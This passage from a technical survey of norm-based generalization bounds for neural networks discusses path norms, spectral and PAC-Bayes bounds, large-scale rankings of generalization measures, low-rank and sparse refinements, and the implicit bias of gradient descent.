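"Overflow" means the result was too large for the 32-bit format, whose maximum is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For ResNet-18, the bound is 0.060 · 1.41 · 1.3 × 10³⁰, or about 10²⁹. If the path norm stayed the same, lowering the bound to 1 would take about 10⁵⁸ times as much data. The calculation also ignores the use of data augmentation, which the theorem strictly doesn't allow, but this hardly matters when the bound is 29 orders of magnitude above 1.

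The L2 path norm squares the product along each route, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It is far smaller than the L1 path norm. Gonon and colleagues think bounds using the L2 norm deserve attention, but their theorem needs the L1 version. For ResNet-18, the two norms differ by a factor of 5 × 10²⁷, which is possible only if the network has at least 10⁵⁵ routes. The L2 column also has a large jump between 34 and 50 layers. Depth may not be the only reason, because the three deepest networks use a newer set of published weights.

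The corresponding bound on the error rate depends on a margin threshold γ that we can choose. It adds the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ to a complexity term in which K is 2/γ. Raising γ shrinks the complexity term, but the largest margin on the training set is only about 30, and above that every example counts as an error. Even at γ = 30, the complexity term for ResNet-18 is about 5 × 10²⁷, so no choice of γ gives an informative bound.

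Gonon and colleagues tested whether ordinary training just happens to find networks with huge path norms when networks with smaller ones would do as well. They trained a ResNet-18 and pruned it in rounds. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights in every convolutional layer and 10% of those in the last layer, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and trained again. After 19 rounds, about 1.4% of the convolutional weights were left and the path norm had fallen from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁷.

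For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks had better test accuracy than the original. Each round lowered the path norm by 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude, so those 11 rounds lowered it by at least five orders of magnitude in total. This was a single run, but it shows that a network can do well on ImageNet with a much smaller path norm than ordinary training produces. The bound for the sparsest network was still around 10¹⁶.

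Replacing the path norm with the matching product of layer norms would not help, since that product is never smaller.

### Training sets of different sizes

A bound proportional to 1/√n may not fall as the training set size n grows, because the norms in its numerator come from the trained network and may change with n too. Nagarajan and Kolter measured this on fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on MNIST. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computing each step from a single example. They stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so they could use γ = 10 for every training set with at most 1% of the examples below that threshold.

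As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell as 1/n^0.43. The distance between the weights and their random initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew about as fast as n. Nagarajan and Kolter put these measurements into the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, using the initialization as the reference point. Both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of at least about 4.8.

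A rough calculation explains the exponent. If the product of five spectral norms grows like n, each grows on average like n^0.2. Both bounds multiply this product by a term that depends on the ratio of each layer's distance from initialization to its spectral norm, and this term grows like n^0.4/n^0.2 = n^0.2. The bounds also divide by √n, so they grow like n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = n^0.7, close to the measured growth rate.

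Bounds based on the number of weights are also vacuous here, but they fall as 1/√n because their numerator is fixed. In this experiment, replacing the number of weights with norms made the bound's trend with n worse.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that distance from initialization still grew with n when they used larger values of γ or the squared loss. Measuring distance from the origin instead did not remove the growth. They also trained networks from the same initialization on two independently drawn training sets. The distance between the two final networks grew with n, so no single reference point can stay close to both.

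The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they do not grow with n in every setting. Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on random subsets of ImageNet, from about 40,000 to 634,000 images, and saw no clear trend in the path norm. If the path norm stays about the same, the bound would fall as 1/√n, although from an enormous starting value. They trained for a fixed 90 passes through the data, not up to a fixed margin, so the two experiments differ in more than architecture and norm.

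More recent measurements suggest there may be no typical trend. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a benchmark of small clothing pictures. They tracked the L2 path norm divided by √n, and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The optimizers were SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

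| Optimizer | Learning rate | L2 path norm divided by √n |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, with no consistent direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error hardly differed between the three. In the last row, the factor 1/√n explains only about a 22-fold drop, so the path norm must have fallen by a factor of several hundred as the data grew. The norms that Nagarajan and Kolter measured grew with more data. Zhang and Louis suspect that the optimizer and learning rate change which solutions training tends to find, and that this affects the path norm much more than the test error. If so, a norm that follows the test error under one training recipe may not do so under another.

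### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures to see whether networks with smaller values also had smaller generalization gaps. Some measures were bounds without their constants, some were quantities that appear in bounds, and others came from experiments alone.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR10. Repeated runs and a further set of networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. Each network trained until its cross-entropy reached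 a fixed low level, 0.01 in the main experiments. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in their generalization gaps.

All the networks used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output to a standard size during training. Jiang and colleagues folded this rescaling into the weights before computing any measure. Without this step, the norm of the weights can be almost arbitrary. Zhang and Louis consider networks whose function does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. They prove that ordinary training of such a network with weight decay has an exact counterpart with an exponentially growing learning rate. After t steps, the counterpart's weights are α^(−t) times as large, for a constant α just below 1, but both networks compute the same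 function at every step. With α = 0.9999, the counterpart's weights are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalization gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is the average over all pairs. For example, if three networks have gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the measure gives 5, 9 and 7, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

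This score can be misleading if one hyperparameter dominates. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks only by depth, with ties broken at random, would reach a τ of 0.362. So they also computed a second score, Ψ. For each of the seven hyperparameters, they computed τ within each group of networks that differ only in that hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups. Ψ is the average of the seven results. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

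Even a high Ψ does not show that a measure explains the gap. More dropout, for example, could change a norm and also lower the gap, without the norm affecting the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a conditional test. For a pair of networks, it measures how much knowing which network has the larger measure reveals about which has the larger gap, when the settings of up to two hyperparameters are already known for both. The score runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and they keep the lowest score over all choices of those hyperparameters. If the relation disappears once the depths are known, for example, the measure was only standing in for depth. The test cannot hold all seven hyperparameters fixed, because then no differences would be left to explain, so some indirect relations may survive it.

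| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth alone | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | 0.036 |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | 0.013 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| L2 path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.024 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0.000 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.023 |
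| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.054 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.164 |

For comparison, the last row shows the scores of someone who knows each true gap up to random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points.

The spectral bound is the kind that Bartlett and colleagues proved. Its τ of −0.54 means that it puts about 77% of pairs in the wrong order, so the network with the larger bound usually had the smaller gap. When only depth varies, its correlation with the gap is −0.91, the same as for a count of the weights. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, but their bounds tend to be larger because the product covers more layers. Depth explains only part of this, because the correlation was also negative for each of the other six hyperparameters, including −0.76 for dropout and −0.67 for the learning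 rate. More dropout made the norms larger and the gap smaller.

The spectral bound does fairly well on the conditional test because that test ignores direction. A measure that is reliably wrong still carries information.

The product of Frobenius norms, which appears in the bound of Golowich and colleagues, ranked networks fairly well when only the weight decay (0.73) or only the learning rate (0.54) changed. But when only the depth changed, its correlation was again −0.91, and over all pairs its τ was −0.30.

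The path norm did best among the norms in the table, with a positive correlation for every hyperparameter. These correlations are for the L2 path norm, so they are not direct evidence for the L1 bound that Gonon and colleagues evaluated.

The best measure in the table is a form of sharpness. It is based on how large the most damaging change to the weights must be to raise the training error to 10%, when each weight may change only in proportion to its own size. A network is sharp if a small change is enough. The measure's Ψ of 0.52 is higher than that of the noisy true gap. On SVHN its Ψ was also 0.52, while the spectral bound's was −0.33. But this measure is only part of a bound, and when Jiang and colleagues put the same kind of sharpness into a complete PAC-Bayes bound, Ψ dropped to −0.06 and the correlation for depth became −0.91.

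### The worst case instead of the average

A measure can do well on average and still always be wrong in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argue that a theory should be judged by its weakest result across the settings it is meant to cover. They tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues while varying the learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (CIFAR10 or SVHN).

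Each of their comparisons is between two configurations that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3. They trained ten networks for each configuration, from different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs per comparison. The score is the share of pairs for which the measure puts the two generalization gaps in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. They left out pairs whose gaps differed too little to distinguish from noise. In total they ranked about 1.6 million pairs.

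Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one comparison. This standard is very strict, since a measure fails it on a single bad comparison among thousands. The results of changing one thing at a time are more informative.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. The exceptions included bounds built from products of Frobenius norms, which sometimes grew with the training set, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. This agrees with what Nagarajan and Kolter found for larger networks. Norm-based measures predicted the effect of changing the learning rate better than the other measures did.

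The measures did much worse when depth changed. Many were wrong in most of the comparisons, and on CIFAR10 none did much better than chance, even on average. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better in some cases. One was reliable when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it went from 4 to 5.

Every measure had a worst-case error close to 100% on comparisons across widths. But these networks were so overparameterized that extra width hardly changed the generalization gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons were left after Dziugaite and colleagues removed the noise.

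Dziugaite and colleagues' results for depth seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found several measures that ranked depths well. However, most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, Dziugaite and colleagues' did not, and the two studies covered different ranges of settings. Both studies found that the path norm did well on average and that spectral measures did badly. Dziugaite and colleagues found no dependable measure for changes in depth or width, which matters for architecture design because both are architectural choices.

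Zhang and Louis found similar instability when they changed the data. They trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 FashionMNIST images, grouped into two classes, and randomized a growing share of the labels. The test error rose, as expected, but under Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate reversed the path norm's trend. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, even though the networks' errors on them clearly differed.

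Zhang and Louis also scored how much each measure varies among networks with nearly the same test error. The number of weights was the most stable measure because it does not depend on training. Path norms and spectral distances were among the least stable. Stability alone is of little use, though, because the number of weights still gets the effect of depth wrong.

### Could the training loss be responsible?

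Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, suggest another explanation for the negative correlations. Jiang and colleagues trained all their networks with cross-entropy, which keeps increasing the norms after a network has fitted its training data. The norms might therefore reflect this growth more than anything related to generalization.

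With two classes, the cross-entropy on an example with margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.0067 at a margin of 5, 0.000045 at a margin of 10, and never zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, enlarging its weights can always lower the loss further, even if no prediction changes. The squared loss doesn't have this effect, because it sets a fixed target for each score and penalizes overshooting.

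But the experiment already limits this effect by stopping training at a fixed cross-entropy, so no network's weights could keep growing for much longer than the others'. With two classes, an average loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6 if all the examples have the same margin. The networks could still need different norms to reach that loss, but a norm-based bound is supposed to account for those differences.

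Dividing by the margin provides a second piece of evidence. If training with cross-entropy only scales up each layer's weights, the normalized margin stays the same (ignoring bias terms). So if such growth caused the negative correlation, dividing by the margin should remove it. Jiang and colleagues report that the division barely changed the correlation for the product of spectral norms, with τ going from −0.56 to −0.57 and Ψ from −0.48 to −0.46.

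The optimizer, like the loss, affects how the norms grow. In Zhang and Louis's experiments at a learning rate of 0.01, the Frobenius norm of the weights kept growing under Adam after the network had fitted the training data, but stayed nearly flat under SGD with momentum. Jiang and colleagues used both optimizers and RMSProp. The comparisons behind Ψ hold the optimizer fixed unless it is the hyperparameter under study, so a mixture of optimizers cannot explain the negative correlations for dropout, learning rate or depth. The path norm correlated positively with the generalization gap in the same networks, trained with the same loss.

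Galanti and colleagues' experiments cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of constraining the norms. They trained convolutional networks with the squared loss, and their norm measure stayed bounded as the training set grew. But they also fixed the Frobenius norm of every layer except the last, and applied weight decay to the last. Those fixed norms could not have grown under any loss. A direct test would be to retrain Jiang and colleagues' collection of networks with the squared loss, leave the norms free, and see whether the spectral bound still tends to be larger for networks that generalize better.

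## Why are the bounds so loose, and how much can be recovered?

Norm-based bounds are loose mainly because their proofs cover cases much worse than those that occur in trained networks. The proofs assume that every layer amplifies errors by its full spectral norm. They count every weight in full, even if a much simpler layer would compute nearly the same function. They also assign a trained network the same complexity as the worst network with the same norms. Theorists have tried to tighten each of these steps.

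### Fifty layers that undo each other

Suppose a network has 50 layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.5. The product of the norms is 1.5⁵⁰, or about 6.4 × 10⁸. If a bound is proportional to this product and to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, offsetting the product takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as many examples. If each norm were 1.1, the product would be only 117.

The network's true Lipschitz constant can be far smaller. Let the odd layers have the matrix U and the even layers the matrix V, where

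U has rows (13/12, 5/12) and (5/12, 13/12), and V has rows (13/12, −5/12) and (−5/12, 13/12).

U stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 1.5 and shrinks (1, −1) to two thirds of its length. Its inverse, V, does the reverse, so both have a spectral norm of 1.5. If an input has no negative coordinates, the ReLUs change nothing and each pair of layers returns its input. The whole network therefore does the same, and its Lipschitz constant on such inputs is 1. Rescaling the hidden units cannot lower the product of the spectral norms here.

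The covering proof multiplies an error in the output of layer 2 by the spectral norm of every later layer, a factor of 1.5⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10⁸. In this network, the 48 later layers actually pass the error on unchanged. Trained layers do not cancel so neatly, but there is no reason why the direction that one layer stretches most should also be the direction that the next layer stretches most. The path norm of ResNet-18, about 10³⁰, is large for a similar reason. It adds up absolute values along every path, which ignores all cancellation.

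### Can the product be removed?

Any upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of all networks with a given product of spectral norms must grow at least in proportion to that product. Bartlett and colleagues consider ReLU networks with one output, at least two units in each of the other layers, and a product of spectral norms of at most r. They prove that the Rademacher complexity of this class is at least a constant times Br/√n when all n inputs have norm B.

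The reason is that the class contains linear predictors with very large weights. For any weight vector w,

w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x).

A network can therefore compute w·x with a first layer whose rows are w and −w, identity matrices in the middle, and (1, −1) as the last layer. The product of the spectral norms is √2‖w‖ · √2 = 2‖w‖, so the class includes every linear predictor of norm up to r/2. These predictors alone have a complexity on the order of Br/√n.

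Bartlett and colleagues note that the norm of the multiplied-out matrices cannot replace the product of the norms, because the matrices can multiply to zero even when the network does not compute the zero function. For example, if the first layer sends a number x to (x, −x) and the second adds the two units, the matrices multiply to zero, but the ReLU network computes |x|. Their lower bound does not include the correction factor in their upper bound, so that factor might still be improved.

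Nong and Ledent (2026) object in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* that lower bounds of this kind reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. Doubling every score doubles the Rademacher complexity of the scores but changes no prediction. They add that the lower bounds do not cover the case where the spectral norms are around 1 or the loss is bounded. The ramp loss, for instance, never exceeds 1, however large the scores are.

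A small example supports the objection. Suppose linear classifiers for points in the plane have weight vectors of norm up to B = 10⁹ and are trained on n = 50,000 inputs of norm R = 1. With γ = 1, the complexity term 2BR/(γ√n) is about 9 million. But a line through the origin can split 50,000 points in at most 100,000 ways, and a bound that counts these splits limits the gap between training and test error to a few percentage points, whatever the norm. A better limit on the error may therefore still be possible, even though the lower bounds rule out a better limit on the Rademacher complexity of the scores.

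Bounds that count weights largely avoid the product of the layers' norms. Approximating a weight between −s and s to within ε takes a list of about s/ε values, and only the natural logarithm of that number enters the bound. If the later layers could magnify an error by 6.4 × 10⁸, ε must be smaller by the same factor, which adds about 20 to the logarithm for each weight.

For one architecture and one training recipe, the bound can still order tasks by difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 with plain SGD and no regularization, once with true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalization gap had leveled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth. Margins divided by the spectral complexity were smaller for random labels than for true ones, and smaller for CIFAR10 than for MNIST. Ordering architectures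 is harder, and Jiang and colleagues found that the spectral bound usually ranked them incorrectly.

### Measuring the stretch on the data

Bartlett and colleagues asked whether a quantity averaged over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. The same idea applies to whole layers. In the 50-layer example, an input of norm 1 never produces activations with a norm above 1.5, as one can check by running the network on the training set.

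However, we cannot put the measured value directly into the bound, because the theorem must also hold for new examples, which might produce larger activations than the training examples. Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma dealt with this problem in 2019 by changing the loss, a technique now known as loss augmentation.

The augmented loss uses a threshold b on the size of a layer's activations. It equals the ordinary loss when an example's activations stay below b, and it rises to its maximum of 1 as they grow beyond b. It is never smaller than the ordinary loss, so a bound on its average over new examples also bounds the test error. If no training example's activations exceed b, the two losses have the same training average. The proof only has to handle activations up to about size b, because the augmented loss stays at 1 beyond that. A union bound over a grid of thresholds makes it possible to choose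 b after training.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use a version of this technique, and so do Nong and Ledent. In the term for layer i of a fully connected network, the original bound contains

B · ‖W₁‖⋯‖Wᵢ₋₁‖ · ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖⋯‖W_L‖.

Loss augmentation replaces the part before layer i, B‖W₁‖⋯‖Wᵢ₋₁‖, with the largest norm of the activations entering layer i on any training example. The norms of the later layers still multiply. In the 50-layer example, their product is 1 for the last layer, about 25,000 for layer 25, and 4.3 × 10⁸ for the first layer. The sum of the factors over all 50 layers falls from about 2 × 10¹⁰ to about 1.5 × 10⁹.

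Removing the rest also requires measuring how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each layer. Ledent and colleagues credit Wei and Ma's bound, and others like it, with greatly weakening the exponential dependence on depth by replacing worst-case sensitivities with measured ones. But the bound is still large for a network that magnifies small changes on its own training examples.

### Noise that fades

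The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ten singular values equal to 1 and 990 equal to 0.01 preserves the length of a signal that lies in the ten directions with singular value 1. It shrinks random noise to about a tenth of its length, because the noise spreads over all 1,000 directions.

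In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang (2018) found that random noise added to one layer of a trained network faded relative to the signal in the layers above. They called this property noise stability and built a bound on it. When random errors fade, replacing a layer with a simpler one that makes small, random-looking errors barely changes the network's output. The simpler layers take fewer numbers to describe, and the bound counts those numbers instead of the original weights.

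This argument made the bounds depend less on both the worst-case product and the full weight count, and much of the later work on compression builds on it. Its main drawback is that the guarantee covers only the compressed network. The original and compressed networks give nearly the same outputs on the training set, but the theorem does not prove that they do on new data.

### Counting the large parts and measuring the rest

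A bound for the original network cannot discard the 990 small singular values in the example, because they are part of the function, but it does not have to count them. Ledent and colleagues choose a threshold τ and split each weight matrix into a large part, which contains the singular values above τ, and a remainder with the rest.

If k singular values exceed the threshold, the large part of a matrix with m rows and d columns has rank k, so about k(m + d) numbers describe it. The remainder may have full rank, but all its singular values are at most τ. Its squared Frobenius norm is therefore at most τ² times the smaller of m and d, and a norm-based covering argument handles it at a cost of roughly

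(squared Frobenius norm) · B²/ε²,

where ε is the precision required. Here "cost" means the logarithm of the covering number, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The table gives the cost of the example matrix for inputs of norm 1.

| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all the weights | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Use the norm of the whole matrix | 1,010 | 101,000 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
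| Count ten directions, use the norm of the rest | 20,010 | 20,990 | 9.9 × 10⁸ |

Each method gives the lowest value in one of the columns. The norm is best for a rough approximation, the split for moderate precision, and counting for very fine precision. The required precision depends on the later layers. If 25 layers follow, each with a spectral norm of 1.5, an error in this layer could grow by a factor of about 25,000, so ε has to be that many times smaller. A large product of norms therefore pushes the bound towards one based on counting weights.

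In the theorem of Ledent and colleagues, a number p between 0 and 2 for each layer controls this choice. Each layer's matrix enters the bound through the sum of the pth powers of its singular values. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2 and approaches the rank as p approaches 0. If all layers use the same p, the product of spectral norms enters the bound with the exponent p/(p + 2), which is 1/2 at p = 2, 1/3 at p = 1, and 0 at p = 0, where only logarithms of the norms remain. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, so we can pick the best p for each layer after training.

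At p = 0, the bound on the gap is on the order of

√( (L/n) · Σᵢ (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁) · rank(Wᵢ) ),

where hᵢ is the width of layer i. For five layers with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs each, and 50,000 training examples, counting all the weights in the same way gives about 22. If every matrix has a rank of exactly 10, the new bound is about 3.2. That is a large improvement, but the bound is still vacuous, even before we put back the constants and logarithms.

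Nong and Ledent use the same idea for sparse matrices. They split a matrix by the size of its individual entries, count the entries above a threshold, and use the Frobenius norm for the others. As p approaches 0, the bound becomes roughly √(L · S/n), where S is the number of nonzero weights in the network. Specifying which weights are nonzero adds only a logarithmic factor.

Neither kind of bound is always better. A 1,000 × 1,000 diagonal matrix has only 1,000 nonzero entries but full rank, so the sparse bound counts on the order of a thousand numbers, while the rank bound counts on the order of a million. If the columns of a matrix of the same size are all nonzero multiples of one dense column, the rank is 1 and the counts are reversed.

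### Tests on CIFAR10

Both groups tested their bounds on networks with three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones. Ledent and colleagues varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000 and trained one network for each width. They constrained the spectral norm of every weight matrix to 1, which largely removes the product of norms from the comparison. They set the margin threshold so that counting low-margin examples as errors lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

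Their bound was lower than the others they evaluated and grew more slowly with width, because the singular values fell off more steeply in the wider networks. In a similar experiment on MNIST, they encouraged low rank by placing four linear layers before each nonlinear one and using the strongest weight decay that still allowed 90% accuracy. Accuracy and the generalization gap stayed about the same as width increased, so a bound that grew more slowly followed the gap better.

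Nong and Ledent trained fully connected networks of widths 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Their bound and the rank-based bound were both much lower than a bound that counts all the weights. When they added loss augmentation, the best values of p rose, so their bound relied more on norms and less on parameter counting. This fits the role of precision in the table above, because using measured activations reduces the factor by which the norms increase the bound.

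These experiments compare the bounds with one another and do not give guarantees. Both groups left out logarithmic factors, and Ledent and colleagues also left out constants, as is common in such comparisons. The training methods also favored the bounds, either by limiting the spectral norms or encouraging sparse weights, and ordinary training may leave less of this structure for the bounds to use.

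Nong and Ledent state that their bounds remain vacuous for networks of realistic size and depth. They expect the same of any uniform-convergence bound without a data-dependent prior. In a rough calculation with L = 8 layers and n = 50,000 examples, √(L · S/n) is at most 0.5 only if S, the number of nonzero weights in the network, is no more than about 1,560. A single fully connected layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs has 160,000 weights.

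Ledent and colleagues likewise call their bounds vacuous for large networks, unless someone aggressively optimizes the bound. They also point out that most research on low rank in trained networks finds it in the activations, while their theorem needs it in the weights. The two are closely related, but activations can have low rank even when the weights do not. If the activations entering a layer span only ten directions across a set of examples, the layer's weights in the other directions have no effect on those examples, but they can still give the matrix full rank.

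### A dimension for each trained network

Norm bounds already depend partly on the trained network, because its norms determine which class the theorem uses. But the theorem assigns the same complexity to every network in that class. A network that computes a simple function therefore has the same bound as one that has memorized random labels if their norms and margins are equal.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, instead assign a complexity to each network separately. As in a PAC-Bayes bound, fix a prior over networks before seeing the data. After training, consider all networks whose losses are within an average distance ε of the trained network's losses. If the prior gives this neighborhood a probability π, the trained network's pointwise dimension at scale ε is ln(1/π). For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with high probability, every network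 satisfies

gap ≤ C · min over ε of [ ε + √( ln(1/π)/n ) ] + a small term in δ and n,

where C is a constant.

A network has a low dimension if many others behave almost like it. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ networks drawn from the prior is close enough, the dimension is about 230, and with 50,000 examples the square root is about 0.07. If the prior is uniform over a finite class H and no other member is close enough, the dimension is ln|H|, as in the finite-class bound. A larger ε can lower the dimension a great deal, because more networks count as close.

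Li and Xu also prove that, for any prior, the highest value of this complexity in a class is at most twice the largest generalization gap in that class. The bound can still be loose for the network we trained, because the largest gap may belong to a network that memorizes its training data. A network with a gap of zero can still have positive complexity.

The probability π is also impossible to estimate by drawing networks at random, since a dimension of 230 would require about 10¹⁰⁰ draws. Li and Xu therefore calculate a bound on it for fully connected networks. They write the difference between two networks' outputs as a sum with one term per layer. In the term for layer i, only Wᵢ changes, and the change acts on the trained network's activations from the layer below. Changing Wᵢ in a direction orthogonal to all of these activations does not affect the term.

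Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

gap ≲ √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁) · dᵢ ),

where dᵢ is the effective dimension of the features entering layer i. Each of the layer's hᵢ units needs about dᵢ numbers to describe how it responds to the directions in use. The part with hᵢ₋₁ is the cost of specifying which directions those are, since the prior cannot depend on the training data.

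To calculate dᵢ, put the features of all n training examples into a matrix F, one column per example, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of FFᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how much the features vary along one direction. In the basic version of the definition, with R as a limit on the size of the weights, a direction counts only if λₖ is at least nε²/(2R²). It then contributes

½ ln( 8R²λₖ/(nε²) ),

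which is about 0.7 for a direction exactly at the cutoff and 3.0 for one with an eigenvalue 100 times larger.

For the full network, the eigenvalues also include a factor for how strongly the later layers react to a change. Li and Xu measure this with a local Lipschitz constant, which covers only networks near the trained one and is typically much smaller than the product of spectral norms. Even a large factor changes the effective dimension only through a squared logarithm if the eigenvalues fall off exponentially. But if they fall off slowly, a large factor can lift many more directions above the cutoff, so magnified errors can still be a problem.

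For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and an effective dimension of 10, the formula gives 20,000 rather than the million weights in the matrix, even if the matrix has full rank. But the bound still depends on width. With five such layers and 50,000 examples, it is about 1.4, and the effective dimension would have to average about 1.25 to reduce it to 0.5.

### Can it be computed from the training set?

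Li and Xu report that training does compress features to this degree in some networks. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, most layers had an effective rank at or near zero at the chosen scale. Their complexity measure fell as they made networks larger, even though the number of weights rose. The effective ranks fell during training, and SGD with momentum reached solutions where they were low. Li and Xu describe the resulting guarantees as orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones.

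These results depend on features from the training sample, which the unconditional theorem does not allow. That theorem uses the training features together with the average behavior of features over the whole data distribution, which nobody knows. Li and Xu prove a version that needs only the training sample, but it requires an extra condition with two parts:

- In the directions that the training features use, features of new data must not vary more than a constant factor beyond what the training set shows.
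- In all other directions, features of new data must vary so little that they stay around or below the cutoff.

The condition must hold for every layer and scale, and for every network in the class at once, so it is itself a uniform convergence requirement, about features instead of errors. It may not hold automatically, because the network learned its features from the training examples. It could have compressed those examples into a few directions while new examples still spread over many.

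Li and Xu list as an open problem whether natural regularity assumptions on the features imply the condition. They also suggest getting around the problem by splitting the sample, training the network on one part and checking the features on another. But to certify a single network, one could simply use the second part as a held-out test set.

| Source of looseness | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
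| Every layer stretches errors as much as its norm allows | Measure activations on the training set (loss augmentation) | Norms of later layers still multiply unless one measures sensitivities too |
| Every weight counts in full | Replace layers with simpler ones, using noise stability | The guarantee is for the compressed network |
| Every weight counts in full | Count large singular values and use the norm of the rest (Ledent and colleagues) | Needs nearly low-rank weights; vacuous for large networks |
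| Every weight counts in full | Count large entries and use the norm of the rest (Nong and Ledent) | Needs nearly sparse weights; vacuous for large, deep networks |
| All networks in a class get the same complexity | Give each network its own dimension, based on its features (Li and Xu) | Computing it from the training sample alone needs an unproved condition |

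## Which solution does gradient descent pick, and can its preference be written as a norm?

None of the bounds so far depends on how training found the network. The original hope was that gradient descent by itself prefers solutions of small norm, and a version of this is a theorem for linear models. For deep networks, the relevant norm depends on the architecture and the optimizer, and in some cases no norm describes which solution training picks.

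### Least squares, starting from zero

Suppose we fit a linear predictor w·x by minimizing half the sum of squared errors, with more weights than examples, so that many choices of w fit exactly. The gradient is

(w·x₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (w·xₙ − yₙ)xₙ,

so every step adds some combination of the training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it always remains such a combination. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to an exact fit w. Let w′ be any other exact fit, and let v = w′ − w. Both give the same output on every training input, so v·xᵢ = 0 for all i. This makes v perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w itself. By Pythagoras,

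‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²,

and w has the smallest Euclidean norm of all exact fits.

With two weights and the single example x = (1, 2), y = 5, every w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is an exact fit. Gradient descent from zero moves along (1, 2) and stops at w = (1, 2), which has norm 2.24, compared with 3.16 for the fit (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). The solution it reaches depends on the starting point. From (3, 0), gradient descent also moves parallel to (1, 2) but ends at (3.4, 0.8), the exact fit closest to (3, 0), which has norm 3.49.

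### Logistic loss and the largest margin

With two classes, cross-entropy is also called the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin of m. Training data are separable if some linear predictor classifies every example correctly. Since the loss never reaches zero, gradient descent on separable data increases the norm of w without bound. Only the direction of w affects the predictions, and many directions separate the data.

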